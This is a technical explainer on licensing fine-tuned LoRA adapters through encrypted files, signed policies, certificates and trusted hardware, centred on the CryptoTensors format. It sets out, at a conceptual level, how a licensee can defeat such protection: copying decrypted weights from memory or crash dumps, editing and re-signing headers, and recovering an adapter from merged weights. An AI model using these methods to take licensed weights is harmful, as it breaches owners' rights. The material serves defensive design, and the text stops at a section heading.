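# Licensing fine-tuned AI capabilities with encrypted adapters and trusted hardware

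## Adapters, encryption and certificates

Fine-tuning is the further training of a general AI model (the base model) on examples of a particular job, such as summarising council meetings or filling in a hotel booking from a conversation. What the model learns often fits into a small separate file, called an adapter, which a computer combines with the base model whenever somebody wants the specialised skill. The adapter's owner can license it by encrypting it, letting copies circulate, and giving the decryption key only to holders of a valid licence. Stronger versions of the scheme also rely on processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of memory that is closed to whoever operates the computer.

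Most companies that sell access to a model keep its weights, the numbers set by training, on their own servers, and customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). Customers never hold the weights, so they cannot copy them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, a proposal for an encrypted model file format, observe that many commercial deployments depend on such private hosting or on legal agreements. With hosting, however, a hospital or law firm has to send its records to somebody else's machine, and the model's owner has to run the servers, which Zhu and colleagues consider impractical for smaller teams. Licensing an encrypted adapter is of interest mainly where one of these drawbacks is too serious to accept.

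### What an adapter contains

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, i.e. rectangular tables of numbers. At each step the model takes a list of numbers x, which represents the text it is processing, and multiplies it by a matrix W₀ to obtain a new list y. Full fine-tuning may change every number in every matrix, so its product is a file as large as the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, conjectured that the change is much simpler than the matrix it alters, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves W₀ as it was and trains only the thin pair:

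y = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

In the second term, A first reduces x to r numbers, and B then expands them back to full width. The model adds the result to what the base model computes. The adapter's rank is r, and the constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the result. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

An adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width, and a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16, which makes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 1/128 of the original. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up about 262 kilobytes and the matrix 33.6 megabytes. The saving grows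 with the width of the model, because doubling the width of a square matrix quadruples its size but only doubles the size of an adapter at the same rank.

Hu and colleagues used rank 4 for GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, and adapted only two kinds of matrix. This cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions needed about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Other adapters adapt more kinds of matrix. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) uses rank 16 and α = 32, so α/r is 2. Its adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 392 thin matrices across 28 layers, or seven pairs per layer.

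A small adapter can perform as well as full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million adapter weights for the model RoBERTa-large and averaged 89.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning of all 355 million weights. These are old models and fairly easy tasks by current standards, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks need more trainable weights.

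The learned skill is stored in its own file, which is useful for licensing. An owner can send 35 megabytes to a customer who already has the base model, and a machine with the base model in memory can switch adapters without reloading it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are already shared on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. An adapter is useless without its base model, because BAx is a correction to W₀x and training fitted it to one particular W₀. This protects the owner very little when anyone can download the base model for free.

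An adapter can also be merged into its base model. Hu and colleagues recommend adding (α/r)BA to W₀ before use, because the merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one. Anyone who obtains the merged weights can subtract the public W₀ and recover the adapter's whole contribution, so an owner who wants to protect an adapter also has to protect the merged model.

### Authenticated encryption

Encryption uses a secret key to turn readable data (plaintext) into unreadable data (ciphertext). Hiding the content is only half of what an adapter owner needs, because with some ciphers an attacker who cannot read a file can still alter it, and the recipient would load damaged weights without noticing. Authenticated encryption does both jobs together. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, an internet standards document, defines the operation by four inputs:

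- a secret key;
- a nonce, a value that the encrypting party must not use twice with the same key;
- the plaintext;
- associated data, which remains readable but which nobody can change undetected.

Encryption outputs the ciphertext. Decryption takes the key, the nonce, the associated data and the ciphertext, and returns either the original plaintext or the single symbol FAIL.

AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a common choice for encrypting adapters. Dworkin specified GCM for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*. Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it with 256-bit keys. Li and colleagues put the adapter's identifier, a version number and a hash of the plaintext (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes) into the associated data. Decryption then fails if somebody relabels one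 adapter as another.

AES itself appears to be secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack, found with an AI model, on a version of AES with fewer rounds, the cipher's repeated scrambling steps. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, noted that the attack reaches 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128 and poses no threat to the full version. A licensor has more reason to worry about what encryption doesn't do. McGrew places access decisions and protection against replay, the re-use of old messages, outside the specification. The right key will decrypt the file even if the licence has expired, so someone must decide separately who receives the key.

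### Signatures and three kinds of certificate

The signer of a document creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that it has not changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, which matters if the owner and customer later disagree about the terms. Signing does not hide the content, so an owner will normally encrypt the weights and sign the terms.

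A certificate is a signed statement that others rely on because they trust the signer. Adapter licensing involves three kinds, which are easy to confuse because they share a name.

| Certificate | Who signs it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence certificate | The adapter owner or the owner's agent | Who may use which adapter, under what conditions and until when |
| Signing-key certificate | A certificate authority that the reader already trusts | Which person or organisation a public key belongs to |
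| Device certificate | The chip maker | That a key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type |

Suppose a hospital asks for the key to a radiology adapter. The key broker, the service that decides whether to release the key, checks the licence certificate to see whether the hospital may use the adapter. It uses the signing-key certificate to confirm that the signature on the licence is the owner's. If the terms require protected hardware, it also uses the device certificate to verify the machine's signed report about itself (attestation). In that case it needs both the licence and device certificates because neither one shows both that the hospital has paid and that the chip is genuine.

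Certificates for signing keys and devices usually come in chains, in which a root authority certifies an intermediate one, and so on down to the key. Zhu and colleagues' file format can include such a chain, in the common X.509 format, to identify the key that signed the file. In Li and colleagues' system, the customer and the adapter owner both start from Intel's root certificates when they check the hardware.

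Everything in the table depends on signatures that nobody can forge, and one widely used family of signatures came into doubt in the first week of December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name an algorithm. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of methods to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed this.

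If the inference is right, a forger could in time issue licences in the owner's name or rewrite the conditions attached to an adapter, because Zhu and colleagues sign their files with Ed25519, one of the schemes in question. The encrypted weights would not be exposed in the same way, since AES does not use elliptic curves. However, an eavesdropper who had recorded the connection used to send the decryption key might recover the key if that connection relied on the weakened curves. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Valsorda advises moving to two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, but warns that ML-DSA is less widely supported.

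### Two senses of sealing

A sealed adapter is an adapter that its owner has encrypted under a licence. The file can be stored on any number of machines, and anyone with the key can decrypt it on any of them.

Hardware engineers use "sealing" in a narrower sense. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 31 TEE designs, uses it for encrypting the data that an enclave, one running instance of a TEE, has to keep between runs. In the basic case the key is tied to one chip, so the data can't be decrypted on another machine. Some designs also require the same software, identified by its measurement, a hash of the code in the enclave. Others are less strict and let all enclaves signed by the same developer open each other's data, or let an enclave carry a policy for moving its data to a different host. Sealing is discussed explicitly for only 10 of the 31 designs.

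One system can use both operations. A licensee's enclave might receive the key to a sealed adapter and then hardware-seal that key to its own chip, so that it can restart without requesting the key from the broker again. This is convenient for the licensee but makes it harder for the owner to end the licence early.

### Parties and adversaries

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, while a processor works on it). Encryption works well for the first two. The sealed file protects the adapter at rest, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, protects the key in transit. Protecting data in use is harder because an ordinary processor needs the unencrypted weights to multiply by them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Zhu and colleagues note that a single pass through a model of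 only about 100 million weights takes several minutes. A TEE instead keeps the weights readable inside protected memory, and the hardware blocks access from outside it.

Licensing an encrypted adapter involves four roles. The adapter owner holds the rights to the adapter, and the licensee has permission to use it. The machine operator runs the computer that hosts the adapter, and the key broker releases or withholds the decryption key. One party may fill several roles. In the design of Li and colleagues, a cloud company operates the machine, and the adapter owner checks that machine and sends the key directly, without a separate broker. The licensee also wants to hide its prompts from both the cloud company and the owner. A hospital that runs the adapter in its own server room is both licensee and operator, which changes the security problem much more than the choice of cipher does.

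Zhu and colleagues set out to stop one kind of attacker, a thief who has only the file and not the keys. The thief can copy the file, inspect it and try to reverse engineer it with any available tool. They assume that the key broker is trustworthy and do not address how to protect it. On that assumption, authenticated encryption is enough, however many copies of the file are in circulation.

The other adversary is a licensee who controls the machine. This licensee passes every licence check and receives the key legitimately, but then wants to keep using the adapter after the licence ends, or to sell it. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host operating system, storage and network. Their attacker is the cloud operator, but a licensee with its own server has the same powers and can also open the case. Schneider and colleagues include attackers who tap the connection between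 processor and memory, which some designs resist, and attackers who cut into the chip, which no design in their survey resisted. File encryption does not stop the licensee, because the weights must be decrypted on the licensee's machine for the adapter to be used.

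## How an adapter is encrypted and tied to a licence

An owner encrypting an adapter has to decide which parts of the file to encrypt, where to keep the keys and how to attach the licence terms. CryptoTensors, a format Zhu and colleagues proposed in December 2025, handles all three in one file. It extends Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face that many open models use. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (here, a table of weights). The weights follow in the body.

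Zhu and colleagues encrypt only the body of the file and leave the header readable. A loader, the program that reads a model into memory, uses the header to find the tensors it needs. If the header were encrypted too, the loader would have to decrypt the whole file first. Each tensor keeps its original length and position, so ordinary Safetensors software can open a sealed file, but without the key it reads only meaningless numbers. Speed matters little for a file as small as an adapter, but the compatibility lets the owner distribute a sealed adapter through the same public sites as an open one.

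Anyone who downloads the file can read its header, see which layers the adapter changes, and work out the adapter's rank from the shapes listed there. If the owner writes the customer's name and the expiry date into the header, those are public too.

### Two levels of keys

The software encrypts each tensor with AES-GCM under a new random key, called the data key. It then encrypts, or wraps, the data key under a master key and puts the wrapped key in the file's header. A loader needs the master key to unwrap the data keys and decrypt the tensors. Since the file contains no key in usable form, the owner can publish it and keep only the master key secret.

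Giving each tensor its own data key reduces the risk from nonce reuse in AES-GCM. If software encrypts two pieces of data with the same key and nonce, an attacker who compares the ciphertexts can learn about the contents and may be able to forge data. Tensors in a CryptoTensors file never share a data key, so a nonce repeated between two of them would do no harm. The master key encrypts hundreds of data keys, so it still needs a different nonce for each one.

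Wrapping also lets the owner change the master key without re-encrypting the weights. The owner unwraps the data keys, wraps them under the new master key and signs the new header. CryptoTensors (2026), a public library, implements the format and includes functions for this rewrapping. Its most recent release dates from 2 March 2026.

### Policies and the header signature

CryptoTensors adds four fields to the Safetensors header:

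- `__crypto_keys__` gives identifiers and addresses for the encryption and signing keys, but no secret keys.
- `__encryption__` holds a record for each encrypted tensor, with its wrapped key and the corresponding nonces and tags. A tag is a short value that AES-GCM uses to detect changes.
- `__policy__` contains two sets of access rules, one local and one remote.
- `__signature__` is the owner's digital signature over the rest of the header.

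The owner writes the policies in Rego, a language for access rules. The loader evaluates the local policy on the licensee's machine, and the key broker evaluates the remote policy before it releases the master key. The remote policy is much harder to evade, because a licensee who installs a modified loader to skip the local policy still has no master key. The library also lets the owner hand over the master key in a file, which removes this advantage.

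The design allows rules about the hardware or the user, but version 0.2.3 of the CryptoTensors library does not yet pass any information about the machine to the local policy, so the policy cannot enforce them. If the owner writes no policy, both policies default to "allow = true", and anyone with the master key can load the adapter.

The signature and the AES-GCM tags detect different kinds of tampering. If an attacker swapped the data of two encrypted tensors of the same shape in the body of the file, the loader would apply the first tensor's key to the second tensor's data, the tag would not match, and decryption would fail. If the attacker also swapped the two records in the header, each key would again match its data. Decryption would then succeed and put both tensors in the wrong place, but the change to the header would invalidate the signature.

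| Change to the file | What detects it |
|---|---|
| Altering an encrypted tensor | The tensor's AES-GCM tag |
| Exchanging two encrypted tensors in the body | The tags, because each tensor has its own key |
| Exchanging two tensors and their header records | The header signature |
| Editing the expiry date or another policy term | The header signature, which both the loader and the broker check |
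| Editing the header and signing it with another key | Only a check that the signing key belongs to the owner |
| Altering a tensor that the owner left unencrypted | Nothing in the format |
| Substituting an older version that the owner signed | Nothing in the file, so the broker has to refuse it |

AES-GCM could have detected the exchanged records without the signature if the associated data had included each tensor's name. Li and colleagues similarly include the adapter's identifier. The public CryptoTensors library leaves the associated data empty, so only the signature ties a name to its data. Recent doubts about elliptic-curve signatures such as Ed25519 therefore matter more for this format than for one that uses both protections.

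The signature does not protect the weights of unencrypted tensors, because it covers the header, which contains tags only for encrypted tensors. An attacker could change the weights of an unencrypted tensor without changing any signed byte.

### An example licence

Consider again the hospital that wants to use a radiology adapter. The adapter has 392 tensors, like the one that Li and colleagues built for Qwen3-0.6B, and the licence names one organisation, one base model and one expiry date. For software to check these terms, the owner has to state them precisely:

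- The licensee is the hospital, which the licence identifies by a public key as well as a name, because anyone can type a name.
- The licence gives the adapter's identifier and version, so that the hospital cannot use it to obtain a different adapter.
- It identifies the base model by a hash of the weights. Many modified versions of an open model have matrices of the same shape, and the adapter would attach to any of them, with unpredictable results.
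- The licence ends on 30 June 2027.

The owner can write these terms into the remote policy. The signature on the header then also covers the licence, but every renewal requires a new header. Alternatively, the policy can require a valid licence certificate, which the owner issues separately to each customer. This suits an owner with many customers and keeps their names out of a public file.

When the hospital opens the file, the loader and the broker carry out the checks in this order:

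1. The loader reads the header and looks for the field with key information. If the field is missing, the loader treats the file as an ordinary Safetensors file and makes none of the checks below.
2. The loader obtains the owner's public signing key, rebuilds the header without the signature, and verifies the signature.
3. It evaluates the local policy, which may call for device identifiers or an attestation report.
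4. It opens a secure connection to the key broker and sends the header together with the details of the machine.
5. The broker verifies the signature for itself and evaluates the remote policy. It compares the requester with the licensed hospital, the reported base model with the licensed one, and the current date with 30 June 2027. If everything matches, it returns the master key.
6. The loader unwraps the data keys and decrypts the tensors. AES-GCM rejects any of the 392 whose tag does not match.

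The three terms differ in how well the broker can check them. It can test the hospital's identity by asking for a signature from the hospital's private key, and it can read the date from its own clock. A date check in the local policy is weaker than one by the broker, because the hospital's staff can set their own clock back. The base model is the hardest to verify, because the broker sees only the hash that the hospital's software reports, and a modified loader can report any hash. An owner who wants to enforce this term needs evidence from the hardware about what software is running.

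Zhu and colleagues claim only that this process protects the confidentiality and integrity of the weights against a thief who has the file but not the keys. They assume the key broker can be trusted, and they treat protecting the broker and distributing keys as out of scope.

Zhu and colleagues specify what the loader sends and what the broker should check to enforce the licence, but they leave a demonstration with a remote broker to future work. Their experiments test the file format, not licence enforcement.

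### What a signature proves

An owner can also sign weights without encrypting them, so that users can detect tampering. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record with the model's name, its version and a hash of its weights. For a large model, the signer hashes each layer separately, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains that depends on every layer (a Merkle tree). The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

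A valid signature and a matching hash show that the weights are unchanged, but not that the signer owns the adapter. json-seal's *Key Management*, the documentation of a small signing tool, states that the tool accepts whatever public key it finds in the signed file, and that developers who need to establish identity have to add certificates or another outside source of trust.

The same problem could defeat the policies in a CryptoTensors header. An attacker could extend the expiry date, point the header to a new key, and sign the edited header with that key. A loader or broker that accepted any key named in the header would treat the signature as valid. Both therefore need to obtain the owner's public key independently of the header, or require a certificate chain that ends at an authority they already trust. The CryptoTensors library lets users supply a verification key directly instead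 of relying on the header to identify it. Sigstore, a software-signing project, also lets the person checking a signature specify the public key.

The CryptoTensors loader treats a file without the special fields as an ordinary model. An attacker who can replace the hospital's file could therefore substitute an unsigned adapter, and the hospital would receive no warning. To run only the owner's adapter, the hospital has to configure its software to reject everything else.

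CryptoTensors signatures have a subtler weakness in a dispute with a licensee. The owner signs the AES-GCM tags, not a hash of the weights, and these tags only protect against tampering by people who do not know the key. A dishonest licensee who knows the key could construct an altered adapter with the same tags, and it would still appear to carry the owner's valid signature. An owner who needs to show a court exactly which weights were in the original file would do better to sign a hash of them as well.

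A valid signature from the right person is not evidence that an adapter is accurate or safe, or that the signer had the right to license it. Sharif notes that existing tools sign model files but do not cover the training data or the model's outputs, and proposes signed records for both. The training data record has a field where the developer can state that all the data was licensed. Signing the record makes it hard for the developer to later deny having made the statement, but the statement may still be false.

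### The cost of sealing

Zhu and colleagues tested their software on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, repeating each test 20 times. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, saving a fully encrypted model took on average 62% longer than saving an ordinary Safetensors file; in NumPy, a library for numerical work, it took 61% longer. Writing the largest model to disk from PyTorch took 150 seconds with encryption and 77 seconds without. Peak memory use rose by about half when the software wrote directly to disk.

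Most of the delay came from copying data. Saving a single tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption. The encryption itself took less than 0.05 seconds of that, and copying took almost all the rest. Zhu and colleagues changed the original Safetensors code as little as possible, and they expect to remove some of the copying.

The delay is negligible for an adapter. At the same rate, Hu and colleagues' 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 would take about 24 milliseconds longer to save, plus some overhead for handling hundreds of small tensors. The owner has to do this only once per version.

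The header grows with the number of encrypted tensors, whatever their size. For each one, the library stores a 32-byte wrapped key, two 12-byte nonces and two 16-byte tags, for a total of 88 bytes. The software writes these bytes as 124 characters of text, and the labels and the tensor's name take up more space. Zhu and colleagues measured an average of about 0.25 kilobytes per tensor. At that rate, the hospital's adapter, with 392 tensors, would grow by 98 kilobytes, or about 0.3% of a 35-megabyte file. Qwen3-8B, a full model with 399 tensors, grew by 98.77 kilobytes.

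Owners can reduce the overhead further by encrypting only some tensors. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted a random 10% of the tensors in Qwen3-8B, saving took about 5% longer than with no encryption. They suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model. This makes sense for an owner who ships a public base model and an adapter in the same file, because the base model needs no secrecy.

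There is little reason to encrypt only part of the adapter, since fine-tuning produces all of it and encrypting it all takes a fraction of a second. Zhu and colleagues tested only time and memory, not how much of a model's skill an attacker could recover from the 90% of tensors that remained readable. Those tensors would also lack protection against tampering.

### Other ways to bind an adapter to a customer

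If all customers share one master key, an owner who finds it on the internet cannot tell who leaked it, and replacing it disrupts every customer. Two-level wrapping lets the owner give each customer a different master key while encrypting the weights only once. The owner makes a separate header for each customer, containing the same data keys encrypted under that customer's master key. The *Key Re-wrapping Guide* describes a similar procedure for replacing an old key in Vault, a system for managing secrets. The software updates the small files that contain wrapped keys and leaves the large encrypted files unchanged.

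Separate master keys help the owner manage customers, but they do not limit the damage from a leak. Every header wraps the same data keys, so a customer who publishes them exposes every copy of the file. The owner could avoid this by encrypting the adapter afresh for each customer, which is practical for such a small file. However, all customers would still have identical weights after decryption, so if one of them published the weights, the owner could not use the keys to identify that customer.

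Some software binds an adapter to a computer instead of a customer. Knowledge Space's *LoRA Weight Protection* (2026), an anonymous technical reference, describes an extension that does this for ComfyUI, an image-generation program. The extension uses a keyed hash to turn identifiers from the graphics processor, main processor, network card, disk and motherboard into a single machine code. The owner encrypts the adapter for a list of authorised machine codes, and the extension checks the computer's code before loading the adapter.

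According to Knowledge Space, this method can accept unauthorised computers and lock out honest users. A dishonest user can make an unauthorised computer report the identifiers of an authorised one. An honest user can lose access because a virtual machine's identifiers may change when its operator restores it from a snapshot, or because a cloud company may replace a rented machine with another. AI models often run on virtual or rented machines, so lockouts could affect many paying customers. A device certificate is a better way to identify hardware because it relies on a private key inside the chip rather than on numbers that software can imitate.

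Some commercial products also include licence checks. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, has a Security Add-on that gives separate roles to the model's developer, the vendor who controls access, and the user. According to OpenVINO's documentation, the developer creates licences as small text files, either for everyone or for a particular user, and can limit how long or how many times somebody may run the model. When the user loads the model, the add-on contacts the vendor's licence service over the internet and continues only if the licence is valid. A signed file can't enforce a limit on the number of runs by itself, because the runs have to be counted somewhere, and the user could easily reset a count stored on their own machine.

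The user must run the add-on in a virtual machine, on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records which software has started. The vendor needs a certificate authority that can report whether a certificate is still valid. Intel also describes the add-on as combining licence checks with a TEE. Zhu and colleagues object that encrypted models in OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML work only in particular formats and depend closely on the companies' own software. They designed CryptoTensors to work with the open tools that most developers already use.

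KoalaVault, a commercial service, has since adopted the CryptoTensors format. Its command-line tool, *Koava*, converts Safetensors models to encrypted files, uploads them to KoalaVault's platform and publishes them on Hugging Face. The public CryptoTensors library can obtain keys through external plug-ins, but it loads only plug-ins signed by a provider on its built-in trusted list. In version 0.2.3, KoalaVault is the only provider on that list, so an owner who wants to use another provider's plug-in has to modify the library or persuade its developers to add that provider.

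Developers can also use OpenVINO without the add-on and encrypt models themselves. The toolkit has no model encryption of its own, so its security guide recommends third-party tools such as OpenSSL. OpenVINO cannot run an encrypted model directly. According to its instructions for encrypted models, the application must first decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory and load it from there.

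## Why decrypting at load exposes the weights

CryptoTensors also decrypts weights into ordinary memory before a model can use them. This arrangement, called decrypt-at-load, protects a sealed adapter from a thief who has only the file, but not from a licensee who controls the machine.

### Who can read a program's memory

An operating system gives each running program its own memory and stops other programs from reading it. The system's administrators can override this separation, and memory can also reach places that nobody planned:

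| Route | Who can use it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | IT staff, or an intruder who gains their privileges | The memory of every program |
| Debugger, a tool for inspecting running software | The administrator, and often the user who started the program | The memory of that program |
| Hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Whoever operates the physical server, such as a cloud company | All the memory of the virtual machine |
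| Crash dump, a file that the system may write when a program fails | Anyone who can read the file or its backups | The program's memory at that moment |
| Swap file, disk space that the system uses when memory runs short | Anyone who can read the disk | Whatever the system moved there |

Crash dumps and swap files can leave weights on a disk long after the program has closed, even if nobody meant to copy them. A hospital that sends a crash dump to a software supplier for diagnosis might send the adapter with it.

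### From the licence check to the GPU

The licence check exposes nothing of value. The loader reads a public header, and the hospital proves its identity with its own private key.

The exposure begins when the loader receives the master key from the key broker. TLS protects the key in transit, but the loader needs it in readable form to unwrap the data keys. The CryptoTensors library holds prepared keys in the program's memory so that several threads can share them. It omits the keys from its debugging messages, which keeps them out of log files, but a crash dump can still contain them. The master key is only 32 bytes long, and anyone who copies it can decrypt the public file at any time without contacting the broker again.

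The loader then decrypts the tensors, which briefly puts several copies in system memory. Zhu and colleagues found that loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes briefly took up almost 900 megabytes, because memory held the encrypted data, the decrypted data and a second decrypted copy for Python. For the whole of Qwen3-8B, peak memory in PyTorch was 46,984 mebibytes, about three times the 15,823 for an ordinary Safetensors file. In NumPy the increase was only about 50%, because ordinary loading there already makes an extra copy.

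Newer versions of the library may need less memory. According to the CryptoTensors documentation, PyTorch and NumPy can now use the decrypted data without copying it again. This reduces the number of readable copies from two to one.

The library decrypts a tensor when a program first requests it, then keeps the decrypted version for later requests. In Zhu and colleagues' PyTorch test, the first request for a large tensor took 0.458 seconds and the second took 0.193 seconds. Tensors the program never requests stay encrypted, but this rarely protects an adapter, because the model normally uses all of the adapter's tensors for every piece of text.

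The program then copies the weights to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). An ordinary GPU stores them there unencrypted, and the administrator controls the driver that manages this memory. The copy in system memory may also remain, since releasing memory does not normally erase its contents.

Zhu and colleagues measured the whole process in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. A token is a word or part of a word, and the accelerator is the GPU or similar chip that does the calculations.

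| | Transformers, ordinary file | Transformers, encrypted file | vLLM, ordinary file | vLLM, encrypted file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading time (seconds) | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
| Tokens per second | 22.0 | 22.3 | 115.9 | 112.9 |
| Accelerator memory (gibibytes) | 15.31 | 15.31 | 15.30 | 15.30 |

Encryption made loading much slower but had almost no effect on generation speed, because after loading the accelerator uses the same readable weights it would have received from an unencrypted file. Zhu and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage for users, who wait for decryption only once. It also means the encryption no longer protects the weights by the time the model produces its first token.

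These figures are for a full model. At the same rate, a 35-megabyte adapter would load in about 0.05 seconds, plus some overhead for its many small tensors. Performance is therefore no obstacle to encrypting an adapter, and whether encryption is worthwhile depends on whom the owner wants to keep out.

### Merging the adapter

If the hospital merges the adapter into a public base model, anyone who copies a merged matrix can subtract W₀ to recover (α/r)BA. This difference has rank at most r, so it can be factored into two thin matrices and stored in a small file. The factors may differ from the owner's B and A, but a thief does not need the originals, because any pair with the same product gives the same outputs. For any invertible r × r matrix M, BM and M⁻¹A are such a pair, since (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA.

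Computers store merged weights with limited precision, so the recovered adapter contains small rounding errors. Knowledge Space, the anonymous reference on adapter protection, suggests making these errors larger by rounding more coarsely, training briefly on noise, or merging several adapters. It still rates merging only 2 out of 10 as protection. Larger errors could also make the adapter worse for the paying customer.

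Keeping the base model private would prevent a thief from subtracting its weights from the merged model to recover the adapter. But the merged model works by itself, so a thief who only wants its skill at radiology doesn't need to extract the adapter.

### Why software alone cannot hide the weights

The hospital's server illustrates a general argument about software that runs on somebody else's computer:

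1. To run the adapter, the processor needs the weights in a form that it can calculate with.
2. The licensee controls the processor and chooses all the software that runs on it, including the operating system.
3. Licensed software cannot reliably detect tampering by the licensee, who can also alter the result of any check it makes.
4. The licensee can therefore obtain whatever the licensed software can use, including the weights.

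Homomorphic encryption is the main exception to the first premise, but it is far too slow for models of this size. Another idea is to rewrite the program to calculate with disguised weights and never restore the originals. But the licensee could copy the program and the disguised weights together, and the copy would work just as well on another machine. To prevent this, the owner would have to tie the program to something the licensee can't copy, such as a key inside a chip.

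The second premise is false if the owner runs the model on its own servers. It is also at least partly false if the licensee's processor has memory that the licensee can't read, as in a TEE. These are the two most practical ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, and both depend on who controls the hardware.

Developers sometimes try to make the third premise false by adding checks for debuggers or altered files. The licensee can remove these checks or make them always pass. A remote key broker does not solve the problem, because a modified loader can send the broker the same messages as the original and then save the decrypted weights.

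This argument shows that a licensee can copy the weights, but not how much work copying takes. In *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, a survey of AI security on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption methods and unusual software. An adapter in the CryptoTensors format has less of this protection because it works with standard tools and has a readable header.

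### Evidence from phone apps

Phone apps are a good test of the argument because their developers send models to other people's devices. In an early large study, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) did not encrypt the models at all.

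Sun and colleagues then examined 82 of the apps that seemed to use encryption, acting as a moderately skilled attacker who runs an app on their own phone and inspects it with a widely available tool. They activated the model in 29 of the apps and obtained readable weights from 18 of those (62%, though the paper gives 66%). Many apps shared the same models and protection, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps. The researchers picked most of the 82 apps for their variety and the popularity of their models, so 62% is not a reliable estimate for encrypted apps in general. The 11 failures don't show that those models were safe, because the researchers deliberately kept their tool simple.

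One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive, and encrypted the archive too. Sun and colleagues still found the models readable in memory, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use them.

The licences were also easy to copy. Companies that sold face-recognition models often supplied a licence file, which their software checked before decrypting the model. App developers shipped this file unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, and they considered illegal use likely. Twelve companies shared one of these licences. A licence that names the hospital's public key is harder to misuse in this way.

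The models in this study were no larger than about 20 megabytes, and most of them recognised faces or identity cards. Huang and colleagues describe DeMistify, a later tool that automates more of the attack by finding, extracting and reusing the models in apps on a large scale. They conclude that decryption during use still exposes encrypted models. They consider such attacks practical on the attacker's own device, but more demanding on someone else's. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* and found that half of the proposed defences deal with attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft, while only about a quarter of the papers on attacks cover them.

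Some developers still leave models unencrypted. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368. These models come with the device and Apple does not license them separately, so the result is better evidence of how common unencrypted models are than of how well licensing works.

### Why expiry and revocation fail

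The hospital's licence ends on 30 June 2027. On 1 July the broker no longer releases the master key, so if the hospital has kept only the sealed file, it can no longer load the adapter. This works well when an honest licensee forgets to renew.

If someone at the hospital saved the decrypted adapter in May as an ordinary Safetensors file, that file would have no policy, expiry date or encrypted keys. The CryptoTensors loader would treat it like any other open model and would never contact the broker. Revocation, which ends a licence early, would also fail, because the broker can refuse future requests for the key but cannot disable a copy that works without it.

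Changing the master key does not help either, because the old weights still work. The owner can train a better version and encrypt it under new keys, which gives the hospital a reason to renew, but the hospital can keep using the old version if it is still good enough.

Expiry can fail even when nobody has saved a copy. In the procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe, the loader and the broker check the policies only before decryption. A server that loaded the adapter before the license expired could therefore keep using it until somebody restarts the program. The owner could add software that requests permission from the broker every hour, but a licensee who controls the server could remove it.

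### Wiping and guarding memory

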